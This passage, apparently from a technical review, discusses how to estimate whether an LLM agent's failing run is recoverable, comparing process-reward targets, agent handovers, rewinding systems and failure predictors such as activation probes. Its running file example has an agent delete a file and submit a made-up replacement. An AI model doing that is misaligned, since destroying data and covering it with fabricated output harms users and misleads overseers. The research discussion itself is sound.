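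Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding an agent with the advantage under any policy μ, strong or weak, preserves the best policy. This again follows from the performance difference identity, which implies that the agent's total reward is, on average, its expected score minus that of μ. The score of μ is the same whichever agent is being trained, so ranking agents by their average total reward gives the same order as ranking them by expected score.

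Changing μ therefore changes only when in the run the agent receives its reward or penalty. Suppose that in the file example a stored copy exists, but the agent deletes the file, writes a made-up replacement and submits its work, which fails. With some invented values for the intermediate states, the advantages are:

| Step | Original agent | Stronger agent | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
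| Delete the file | −0.58 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Write a made-up replacement | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Submit | −0.01 | −0.60 | −1 |
| Total | −0.60 | −0.90 | −1 |

Each total equals the run's result, 0, minus the policy's success rate at the start. With the original agent's values, nearly all the blame falls on the deletion. The best possible policy could still have restored the file just before submission, so with its values all the blame falls on the last step, which is no more informative than a reward for the final outcome.

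The theorem of Jia and colleagues guarantees that the reward favors the right policy, but gives little information about how easily the agent can learn it. Their error bound assumes that the agent learns a nearly optimal policy for the given reward. A prover that always fails would also satisfy the theorem, even though its advantages are 0 until the step that completes the task.

### A target that needs only a reference policy

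The optimal value is hard to estimate because nobody has the best policy to run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, define a related target that needs only completions from a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it was before training. They add a penalty for moving away from that policy, which is common practice in training language models. If the reference policy succeeds from a state with probability p, the label for the state is

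(1/η) ln(1 − p + p e^η).

A larger η means a smaller penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The label approaches p as η approaches 0 and, for any p above 0, approaches 1 as η grows.

| Success rate of the reference policy | η = 2 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state B, no copy) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 (state A, copy exists) | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The 0.61 is the best score any policy could get from state A after the penalty is subtracted. A policy that always succeeded there would make success 50 times as likely as the reference policy does, so its penalty would be (ln 50)/η = 3.9/10 = 0.39 and its score would be 1 − 0.39 = 0.61.

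This target also keeps the same meaning as the agent changes. Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy under the penalty gives the same label if we replace the first formula with a second that gives extra weight to failures. In state A with η = 10, that policy succeeds 99.8% of the time, and the second formula again gives 0.61.

In practice, the label depends on how many of the reference policy's rollouts succeed. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 completions per step. In state A, all 16 would fail about seven times in ten, giving a label of 0, the same as in state B. If one succeeded, the estimate of p would be 1/16 and the label 0.72. So the formula separates 0.02 from 0 much better than the plain success rate does, but only if at least one rollout succeeds.

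They trained critics on these labels and used them to choose among several answers. Accuracy was about 1% higher than with earlier process reward models on grade-school maths and 2 to 3% higher on competition problems. After trying values of η from 0.1 to 15, they used 2 for one model's labels and 10 for the other's. The same success rate can therefore get very different labels, depending on which η works best in training.

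### The best target for training can be a poor test for dead ends

The file example shows the conflict between training an agent and finding dead ends. The table gives the values when the prover is a best-of-K version of the original agent. In state B, all these values are 0.

| Prover | Value of state A | Value after restoring the file | Advantage of restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
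| Best-of-4 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Best-of-32 | 0.48 | above 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Best-of-128 | 0.92 | above 0.99 | 0.08 |

Of these provers, best-of-4 gives the strongest reward for restoring the file, so it is the most useful for teaching the agent to do so. But its value for state A is only 0.08, which is hard to distinguish from the value of a dead end. Best-of-128 comes much closer to V* and clearly separates A from B, but it hardly rewards restoring the file. The most useful training target therefore need not be the closest estimate of V*.

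A very strong prover remains informative about steps that nobody can undo. Under the original agent, deleting the file lowers the value by almost the same amount whether or not a stored copy exists. Under best-of-128, it lowers the value by 0.08 if a copy exists and by 1.00 if none does. The argument that strong provers cannot distinguish steps comes from maths, where V* is nearly always 1. Agents that act on files, accounts or databases can do permanent damage, and a strong prover's values would show which steps cause it.

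A developer cannot get this benefit just by applying the best-of-K formula to an existing critic. Setlur and colleagues computed their best-of-K values this way, from a critic trained on the agent's own rollouts. This works for K = 4, but a large K magnifies the critic's errors. If the critic gives state B a score of 0.01 instead of 0, the best-of-128 formula turns this into 0.72, and a dead end looks recoverable. The formula also preserves the order of the critic's scores, so it cannot correct a critic that ranks B above A. Actual attempts by a stronger policy would avoid both problems but require many more rollouts.

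The suitable policy therefore depends on the use:

| Use of the critic | Policy whose rollouts should supply the labels | Quantity to use |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast whether this agent will succeed | The agent itself, with its current prompt, tools and limits | Success rate |
| Choose this agent's next step in a search | The agent and a prover that separates its likely steps | Success rate plus the prover's advantage |
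| Train this agent | A prover that separates its likely steps and mostly agrees with it on which are better | Advantage |
| Decide whether a state can be saved | The strongest policies available, with many attempts | Whether any attempt succeeds |

A score from a critic built for one of these uses can mislead when used for another. For example, an advantage of 0 from a training critic could mean that the prover always succeeds from the state, that it always fails, or that the last step made no difference.

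## Can another agent or a fresh attempt succeed where the first agent failed?

Another agent or a fresh attempt can often succeed where the first agent failed. In one software repair that Shen and colleagues studied, they continued the agent's run from step 19 at least 32 times, and it failed every time. They then restarted the same agent from scratch with only the 81 steps that remained after step 19, and it succeeded in seven of eight attempts.

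That was a fresh attempt by the same agent. Another remedy is to hand the unfinished run to a different agent, but a critic's low score is much weaker evidence about whether that will work.

### The gain from handing over a state

Suppose agent π is at work in state s and agent μ could take over. The handover gain is the change in the probability of success:

V^μ(s) − V^π(s).

A critic trained on π's rollouts estimates only V^π(s). The gain is at most 1 − V^π(s), because V^μ(s) cannot exceed 1, so a high score rules out a large gain. A low score leaves room for a large gain but does not show that there is one. The file example has one state of each kind:

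| | State A (a stored copy exists) | State B (the only copy is gone) |
|---|---|---|
| The original agent continues | 0.02 | 0 |
| The stronger agent takes over | 0.70 | 0 |
| Handover gain | 0.68 | 0 |
| The original agent starts again after a reset | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Suppose we subtract 0.1 in success probability for calling the stronger agent. The net gain from the call is then 0.58 in state A and −0.1 in state B. The original agent's score is near 0 in both states, so a low V^π alone does not justify asking for help. The newer agent can also do worse than the old one, as it did by 0.15 in state C, where the old agent had correctly removed an outdated settings file.

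The last row assumes that the developer can reset the whole environment, for example from a saved image that the agent cannot reach. A reset brings back the missing file in both states, so a fresh attempt has the same chance of success in each. The developer needs only V^π(s) and the agent's success rate from the start to decide whether to start again, and a good critic of π can estimate both. But a successful fresh attempt doesn't show that state s was recoverable, because the new run never passes through s.

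### Stronger models take over a weak model's failed runs

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) directly tests handovers between agents. Letta, which builds long-running agents, had the small model GPT-4o-mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and kept the failed runs. It then started five other models from the files and commands those runs left behind: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, all since superseded.

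From a clean start, the five models solved 26.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks on average. When they took over from failed runs, they solved 11.2%, a relative drop of 57%. Each success after a takeover shows that the failed run had ended in a recoverable state, at least for an agent with a new allowance of turns.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the two averages probably cover different tasks. Only tasks that GPT-4o-mini failed can appear in the recovery test, and those tend to be harder. If GPT-4o-mini had solved 10 tasks out of 100, and the other models had solved 80% of those 10, their clean score on the remaining 90 would be (26.3 − 8)/90, or about 20%, so the selection of tasks alone would account for 6 of the 15 points. The test also doesn't have GPT-4o-mini continue its own runs, so it measures V^μ in these states but not the handover gain.

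The ranking of the models changed too. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score from a clean start, 34.8%, but came third at recovery. GPT-5 came first at recovery, although its clean score of 20.2% was below average. The o4-mini model had the lowest clean score but recovered much better than GPT-4.1. GPT-5 may only have lost less than the others after a failure, rather than doing better than it did from a clean start. With five models, some of the change in ranking could also be due to chance. Still, a developer who chose the replacement agent by its clean score would have picked Claude 4 Sonnet over GPT-5, which recovered better.

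Letta also varied how much the new model learned about the failed run. It received either the changed files alone, the files and a summary of the earlier commands, or the files and every command. Models did worse with the summary than with the files alone, and worst with the full history. All three conditions start from the same failed runs, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain this result. The extra information made success less likely even though it was true and a model could have ignored it.

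### Misleading context and damaged environments

A state includes both the environment and the agent's context. A misleading transcript can lower V^π a lot, but by itself it rarely lowers V*, because the best policy can ignore the transcript and reread the files. This fails only if too few steps remain or if the transcript holds the only record of something the agent needs. A damaged environment can lower V* to 0, because ignoring the transcript doesn't restore a deleted file.

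Maths problems have no environment to damage, so they isolate the effect of context. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on problems that each model could already solve. They cut off a model's reasoning, inserted a passage the same model had written about a different problem, and let it continue to see whether it would return to the original problem.

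On the maths problems that every model had solved in all eight of its attempts, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. On coding problems chosen the same way, the figure was 59.1%. The ability to recover had little to do with strength on ordinary benchmarks, as some of the maths results show:

| Model | Average on maths benchmarks | Recovery after the distraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2% | 95.2% |
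| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% |

The best model on the benchmarks was the second worst at recovering. Every model normally solves these problems reliably, so the failures come from the inserted text. An agent that takes over a failed run faces a subtler distraction, because the transcript concerns the right task and only its conclusions are wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether models handle this kind of distraction better or worse.

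Li and Goyal also tested the opposite handover, in which a weaker model continues a stronger model's correct reasoning. They chose problems that the weaker model had solved at most once in eight attempts, and gave it between 20% and 80% of a stronger model's solution. On the maths problems that all the tested models found this hard, no model then solved more than 9.2%. On coding problems the best result was 47.3%, but most of the reasoning given to the weaker models already contained the answer. A critic trained on the weaker model's rollouts would therefore give a low score to a position where the stronger model was well on its way to the answer.

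### An agent that overwrites its own evidence

The environment matters more when the work includes steps that the agent's ordinary tools cannot undo. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a library for astronomy files and preserve six deliberately malformed test files. The agent ran a program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote all six with valid files. The agent then wrote new malformed files, but their contents differed from the originals, and it finished with nine of ten requirements met. Unless the originals survived somewhere within its reach, it was in the same position as the agent in state B.

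Their system, also called AgentRewind, saves the transcript and the files in the agent's working directory each time the model makes a decision. The model can ask to return to any saved point, and it writes a note about what went wrong, which stays in its context after the return. In the astronomy task, the agent made the same mistake again, went back to the point just before it, and met all ten requirements. None of 26 fresh attempts met every requirement, because each one restored the original files but also lost the agent's finished repairs.

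Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had ended because the agent kept failing the same requirement. They gave copies of each end state to two agents, one that continued from it and one that could rewind, and prompted both to try a different approach. The agents that continued solved the task in 4 runs (8%), and those that could rewind solved it in 15 (30%).

Only the four successes by continuing show that the end state itself was recoverable. A success after rewinding shows that the earlier state was recoverable, but the damaged state could still have been a dead end. Whether V*(s) is 0 in the damaged state therefore depends on what the agent is permitted to do. If it may rewind, a saved copy of the files counts as a stored copy, and state B becomes state A. The system cannot reverse effects outside the working directory, such as a request already sent to another service.

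Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time on their 82 engineering tasks. The full system solved 87.8% of the tasks, and an agent that only continued solved 62.2%. Together with the experiments above, this allows comparisons in which only the files or only the transcript change:

| Comparison | Files | Transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery-Bench, with the full command history added | Same | Changed | Fewer tasks solved |
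| Li and Goyal, maths | None | Changed | 74.9% recover |
| Shen and colleagues, fresh start instead of step 19 | Nearly the same | Changed | From no successes to 7 of 8 |
| AgentRewind, with the transcript restored as well as the files | Same | Changed | From 65.9% to 87.8% |
| AgentRewind, with the files restored as well as the transcript | Changed | Same | From 43.9% to 87.8% |

Agents whose transcript was cut back while the files were left as they were scored 43.9%, below the 62.2% of agents that never rewound. Their record no longer matched the environment, which probably did more harm than a long record of their own mistakes would have. Removing only the note about the failed attempt also lowered the result, to 51.2%, perhaps because the agent then repeated its errors.

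The engineering tasks favor rewinding because their requirements depend on one another and they involve operations that destroy information, such as rewriting a repository's history or dropping a column from a database. The agent also learns after each submission which requirement it has failed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which the researchers did not build, agents that could rewind solved 83.1% of the tasks and agents that continued solved 78.7%. Agents that started over with notes from earlier attempts solved 70.8%, so a fresh attempt can be worse than continuing.

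### Does a "point of no return" hold for other agents?

Shen and colleagues looked for the step at which each failed run was lost. They studied 47 failed runs by a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 60 by a 9-billion one, on tasks that each model had solved in two to six of its eight original runs. They measured the success rate at checkpoints placed at the start of the run, every fifth step up to step 50, and every tenth step after that. Where the rate fell by 0.25 or more between neighbouring checkpoints, they tested the midpoint and kept halving the gap to narrow down where the drop occurred.

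The point of no return is the earliest step at which the upper limit on the agent's success rate, estimated from 24 continuations, is below 0.15. All 47 runs of the larger model had such a step.

A certificate that a state is lost applies only to the restarted agent and the number of steps it had left. The larger model was never started from a state certified as lost for the smaller one, so the data don't show whether handing over would have helped.

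Their figures for individual runs give good reasons not to extend the certificate to other agents. In 23 of the 47 runs, the point of no return came before the agent's first edit to the repository, so the code was unchanged and mainly the transcript was different. In one run, nine of 32 continuations succeeded from just before a harmless file search and none of 32 from just after it, because the agent had decided at that step to look for the bug in the wrong part of the code. A different agent with the same files and no transcript would have had an ordinary attempt at the task, with slightly fewer steps than usual.

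Two of the certificates apply to the first step. For one of them, all 24 continuations from the start failed, although the agent had solved the same task in two of its eight original runs. The start of a solvable task cannot be a dead end, so this certificate shows only that the agent's success rate was low.

The certificate can be wrong even for the agent itself. By Shen and colleagues' definition, the success rate should stay below the threshold at every step after the point of no return. In one run, that point was step 76, but four of eight continuations from step 94 succeeded, and so did all eight from step 96. The agent had evidently found a way forward that the continuations from step 76 had missed, although it then reached its 100-step limit and failed.

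### When is a fresh attempt worth it?

A fresh attempt makes sense when the agent is more likely to succeed by starting over with the remaining steps than by continuing from the current state. Shen and colleagues calculated the effect of restarting at the first step where this difference in success rate was at least 0.10. Expected success on the affected tasks rose from 0.44 to 0.57. Waiting until the certified point of no return gave a lower rate, 0.53, because a later restart leaves fewer steps for the new attempt.

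This calculation assumes that the rule never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. Part of the calculation was checked by restarting the agent 240 times, eight times for each of the 30 failed runs that had a restart point. The restarted runs succeeded 39% of the time, below the predicted 45% but above the 26% for continuing from the same points.

The 0.13 gain is roughly what a very accurate critic of the agent's own success rate would provide for this purpose. Measuring the success rates took hundreds of continuations per run, and a developer who could run that many and check their results would usually have found a successful one along the way. Restarting gained only 0.05 for the smaller model. That model solved 34% of its original runs, and seldom in a few steps, so a fresh start with a reduced allowance helped little.

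A language model can choose the restart point with less compute by reading the transcript and marking the first mistake. Shen and colleagues gave the 47 failed runs to four judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3. The agent's measured success rate did not drop at 66% of the steps the judges marked. The judges identified the step with the largest drop in only 7 of 188 answers. Restarting at the marked steps lowered expected success by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the judges also found mistakes in runs that had succeeded. The two GPT-6 judges found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

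The 66% may be somewhat too high, because many measurements use only 16 continuations from before the marked step and 16 from after it. If the true success rate fell from 0.45 to 0.35, samples of this size would still show no drop about one time in three. But drops that small would not make the judges' labels useful as restart points. The judges were also told to mark something different, the first error in the agent's reasoning or actions, which need not lower the success rate.

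Going back part of the way can be better than starting over, because the agent keeps its earlier progress. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 32-billion-parameter model that operates a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. They restarted the model on tasks it had failed, from different points of the failed run, up to five times each. Restarting just before the first error, at a random earlier step, and at a step chosen by a language model all worked better than starting over. The advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew.

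The same researchers tested whether agents can return to an earlier state by themselves, using only ordinary actions such as closing a window or undoing an edit. They disturbed runs that had been going well and let the agents continue. The 32-billion-parameter model got back to the earlier state less than 1% of the time. The researchers then gave each model a picture of the earlier state and told it to go back there, which raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average across all the models tested. The weights were the same in both cases, so in many of these states, as in state A, the agent could have repaired the damage but did not try.

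The improvement rarely carried over to whole tasks. When Bang and colleagues added explicit returns to full runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, and the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Results varied between runs by about as much as these changes. After an incomplete return, agents sometimes acted on the state they expected instead of the one on the screen. For example, one tried to choose a font from a menu that was no longer open.

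## Do present failure predictors separate a weak agent from a lost state?

Present failure predictors do not separate a weak agent from a lost state. Nearly all of them are trained on whether an agent's runs succeeded, and a failed run gets the same label whether or not another agent could have finished it. Restarts and takeovers avoid this problem by making a second attempt, but predictors are meant to make that attempt unnecessary. Many predictors also distinguish poorly between a failing run and an ordinary run on a hard task, although their published scores look high.

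### Four reasons why a run may fail

The table shows four runs that all fail. The numbers are invented, and the last two rows are states A and B from the file example.

| Why the run fails | Agent's success rate at the start | Agent's success rate now | V* now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is too hard for this agent | 0.02 | 0.02 | near 1 |
| The agent is unlucky later in the run | 0.60 | 0.60 | near 1 |
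| The agent has made a mistake that it will rarely repair | 0.60 | 0.02 | near 1 |
| The state is a dead end | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

All four runs get the label 0, so a single label can't distinguish them. Running the same task repeatedly shows the agent's success rate at the start, which identifies the task that is too hard. Repeated continuations from the current state, or a good critic, also show the success rate from that state. This identifies the unlucky run, in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A perfect critic would score that run 0.60, because the agent's later random choices can't be predicted.

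The unrepaired mistake and the dead end still look almost the same, with success rates of 0.02 and 0. A task can also be impossible from the start, like the software problems with faulty tests that OpenAI's engineers found. The labels for an impossible task look the same as those for a task that is merely too hard for the agent.

### A hard task or a failing run?

Researchers usually score failure predictors by AUROC, the measure called AUC in the V0 results. For a failure predictor, it is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as one half, so random guessing still scores 0.5.

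Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how a predictor can score well without looking at a run. An agent attempted two software repairs ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt the failure rate of its task, which is 0.1 or 0.9. Ten runs failed and ten succeeded, which makes 100 pairs of a failure and a success:

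- In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and their scores tie, which counts as 9.
- In one pair, the failure comes from the easy task and the success from the hard one, so the predictor ranks them wrongly.

The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Among runs of the same task it is 0.5, because every attempt has the same score.

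With hundreds of tasks, pairs from the same task nearly disappear from the calculation. If w is their share of all pairs, then

overall AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks).

In the collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w, the weight of within-task comparisons in a predictor's overall score, was at most 0.00068. If a predictor improved from random guessing to perfect ranking within tasks, and its comparisons between tasks stayed the same, its overall score would rise by only about 0.0003.

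The researchers then measured both scores on about 80,000 runs by three Llama 3 models on software tasks. Each model attempted the same tasks repeatedly, so the researchers could compare the same model's failures and successes on the same task.

| What the predictor sees | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within the same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
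| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| No turns, only the failure rate of that task and model | 0.95 | 0.50 |

A developer doesn't know a new task's failure rate but can partly estimate it from the task's visible properties. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor by Ge and colleagues that reached an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen software tasks using only the task's static properties. That is close to the 0.85 to 0.94 reported for many published predictors that read the run.

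The predictors did even worse on stronger agents. On 67,074 runs by the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC within tasks stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth. In a third collection, with 17 models, it was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Weak agents may fail visibly, for example by repeating a failing command, while strong agents may follow a plausible plan to a wrong result. This is a guess, and the models differ in more than strength.

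The study shows that predictors can estimate V^π fairly well at the start of a task, but early in a run they barely detect how it has changed since. It shows nothing about V*. The within-task score covers only tasks that the agent sometimes solves, so their starting states were all recoverable. For states in the middle of failed runs, the data contain only this agent's final result.

### How well could a perfect critic do?

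A low AUROC within tasks need not mean that the predictor is poor. Suppose that after five turns, half of an agent's runs on a task are in good states, with a 70% success rate, and the other half are in bad states, with a 30% success rate. Then 70% of successes come from good states, and 70% of failures come from bad states. Given one success and one failure, a perfect critic scores the success higher if it came from a good state and the failure came from a bad one, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The critic gives equal scores if both came from the same kind of state, which has probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Ties count half, so its AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70.

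The same calculation gives p² + p(1 − p) = p for any p of at least one half. Luck later in a run therefore limits even a perfect critic. If every run is still in an equally good state after five turns, the best possible score is 0.5.

This limit matters for stopping runs early. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate an agent with a fixed token budget. Using a predictor to stop runs helped only when its within-task AUROC after five turns reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. In the example, a perfect critic would reach 0.84 only if the agent's success rates had already split into 0.84 and 0.16. The early predictors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

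Choosing which tasks to attempt helped much more. With 2 million tokens, a Qwen model solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn. It solved 162 when a method chose each next task based on expected success and token use. The expected success came partly from another model's results on the same tasks, which worked because the two models' success rates were strongly correlated across tasks (0.863). A task that was too hard for one model was therefore usually hard for the other, so handing it over would seldom have helped. But both models failing a task is only weak evidence that it is impossible.

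### What a model's activations reveal before it answers

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would solve a maths or coding problem. Their definition of success explicitly includes the decoding policy, the rule that turns the model's probabilities into an answer, so their target is V^π at the start of the task.

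A set of competition problems had human difficulty ratings based on school students' results. Probes predicted these ratings well, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). They predicted the models' own success rates less well, with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. The human ratings were worse than the probes at predicting which problems GPT-OSS-20B would fail.

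The two kinds of difficulty differed more when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. From the low to the high reasoning setting, its accuracy on maths benchmarks rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Changing the setting changed the policy and the labels, though the weights stayed the same.

The labels also depend on how the answer is chosen. A 1.5-billion-parameter maths model solved 72.4% of the problems with its single most likely answer and 76.3% with a majority vote over five samples, so some problems were failures under one rule and successes under the other. The sampling temperature is also part of the policy, but Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes predicted about equally well across temperatures, so the target can change without becoming harder to predict.

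They used the probes to choose a model for each problem. Each model and reasoning setting in a pool of five had its own probe, and the system picked the one with the highest predicted success after subtracting a penalty for cost. On one maths benchmark, it matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting at about 70% lower cost.

Of these methods, comparing different models' probes comes closest to recognising a weak agent. If one model's probe gives a problem a low score and another's gives it a high one, the problem is too hard for the first model but not for the second. The comparison works only at the start of a task and only for models that already have a probe. Even if all five probes gave a maths problem low scores, its V* would still be near 1.

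### Doomed under one agent

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to do the same job while an agent is working. The study uses 800 recorded runs for each combination of three small models and two environments. In TextCraft, a text game, the agent has to craft an item by following recipes. In WebShop, it has to buy a product that fits a request on a simulated website. After each of the first six rounds, a probe estimates the risk of failure from the activations at the end of the agent's latest action. If the estimated risk is above a threshold, the system stops the run.

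A run has to pass every check to finish, so each check adds to the chance of stopping a run that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues therefore set the six thresholds together, so that a chosen share of those runs passes every check. The table shows how much generated text this saved.

| Environment and model | Tokens saved, keeping about 90% of successes | Tokens saved, keeping about 95% |
|---|---|---|
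| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% |

On TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.86 after one round. On WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.59 and reached 0.90 in the third round. The probe for Llama-3.2-3B was near chance at first.

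"Doomed" here means that this agent will probably fail. The paper's examples are an agent that has misunderstood the task, entered an unrecoverable state or begun to loop. All three are labeled 0, though a different agent could probably still succeed after a misunderstanding or a loop. Some stopped runs were not doomed even for the same agent, since the 90% setting stops about one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded. After one round in a shop, most states are probably recoverable, because the agent can usually go back and search again.

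The probes may also be recognising hard tasks. Ruan and colleagues trained and tested them on separate tasks, which stops a probe from memorising tasks but not from learning which kinds of task this agent fails. They compute AUROC across runs from different tasks and do not report how well the probes rank runs of the same task.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made that comparison for two larger models on software tasks, with ten attempts at each task. Within tasks, their probes averaged an AUROC of 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. The activations still carried a lot of information about the task, and a probe could identify the software repository almost perfectly. The within-task result does not refute Ruan and colleagues, because the models and tasks were different and the data could not rule out a small effect. Recognising hard tasks also saves compute,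 even if it doesn't distinguish the current run from other attempts at the same task.

Either way, the savings show that probes can estimate V^π well enough to be useful, at least for three small agents in two simple environments. They provide no evidence about V*. Ruan and colleagues trained each probe on one model's activations and outcomes, and did not test any probe on an unseen agent.

### Why confidence halfway through a run says little

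Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) got a much more negative result for early prediction in *Last Step Matters*. Their agents answered hard research questions by searching the web and reading pages. At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also calculated several uncertainty measures from its token probabilities. Halfway through a run, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, the agent's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85.

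The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Ruan and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Classifier trained on activations and outcomes | Stated confidence and token probabilities |
| Tasks | Crafting game and simulated shop | Web research and expert-level questions |
| Length of a run | At most 20 rounds, or 10 in the shop | 14 to 32 steps on average, at most 80 |
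| Size of the models | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters |
| Time of prediction | After a fixed number of rounds | After a fixed share of the finished run |

Training on outcomes is probably not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on five of their measures together, and the classifiers did no better than stated confidence alone. But Li and colleagues did not test activations, which predicted failure better than visible behaviour did in Ruan and colleagues' experiments.

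Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal mainly to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, and the average was 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search does little to predict the outcome if the agent is about to drop that line. Confidence was almost unrelated to success before the last change, and the relation grew stronger with every step after it.

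Stated confidence was also far too high, averaging 77% halfway through the runs, when only 31% of them succeeded. As an estimate of V^π, it was wrong about both the overall success rate and which runs were in trouble. The runs that succeeded despite low confidence halfway through were in recoverable states at that point, but we can learn nothing about V* from the failed runs.

Searching and reading change nothing on the web, so a mistake mostly wastes steps and clutters the transcript. But a command-line agent can delete or overwrite files. Li and colleagues therefore expected early confidence to be more informative on command-line tasks, and it was. For three models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78.

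This is consistent with early damage lowering V*, but doesn't establish it. The agents may have repaired their mistakes less often, which would lower V^π and leave V* unchanged. Task difficulty could also explain some of the difference, because the AUROC again compares runs from different tasks.

### Testing a predictor on an agent it has not seen

A developer who replaces an agent needs to know whether the old predictor still works, and *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) tested this. Its model, Precog-RM, turns each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and a small network condenses the whole run into one such list. For a new task, Precog-RM needs a few labeled runs. It averages the lists of the successful runs and the failed runs separately, then checks which average a new run's list is closer to.

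Gill and colleagues used three models of different strength and three benchmarks covering customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. They computed AUROC by comparing runs of the same task, so recognising hard tasks doesn't raise it. On complete runs, the average AUROC was about 0.86 for agents included in training. For an agent left out of training, it was 0.835 when the training runs came from two other agents and 0.795 when they came from one. On an unseen benchmark, Precog-RM did no better than an untrained network.

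These scores are much higher than those in the study of task difficulty, but the test was easier. Precog-RM received complete runs, including the final actions, and labeled examples from the same task, usually four successes and four failures. When it judged unfinished runs and stopped only those it predicted with at least 90% confidence, it ended 45% of the customer service runs early, and 84% of those predictions were right. On medical diagnosis, its early predictions were close to chance.

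Precog-RM's scores also need adjusting before we can read them as V^π. It trains on equal numbers of successes and failures, so even a perfect version would give probabilities for an agent that succeeds half the time. To correct a score, we multiply its odds by the agent's odds of success on the task. For example, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4. If the agent solves the task 10% of the time, its odds are 1/9, so the corrected odds are 4/9, or a success rate of 0.31.

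Gill and colleagues stopped runs early while training an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and used each stopped run's predicted outcome as its reward. When the labeled examples for the predictions came from an 80-billion-parameter model's runs, this saved 47.3% of the training compute. The trained model solved 31.9% of the test tasks, against 35.0% with normal training and 20.8% before training. So another agent's successes and failures were still useful for judging this one, with some loss of accuracy.

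Gill and colleagues found that part of what predicts V^π carries over between agents, but their study provides no evidence about dead ends at the start of a task. They discarded every task on which all ten of an agent's trial runs failed, because those tasks had no successes to compare with the failures. A weak agent is hardest to distinguish from an impossible task in exactly these cases.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers far more agents. It trained failure monitors on runs from four benchmarks, spanning 17 agent programs and 39 underlying models. With alarms set to go off in about 10% of successful runs, the monitors caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. The paper states that performance on unseen tasks and agents "remains unmeasured". Because each monitor learned from a mixture of agents, it is trained to predict the pooled success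 rate described earlier, which may not be right for any single agent.

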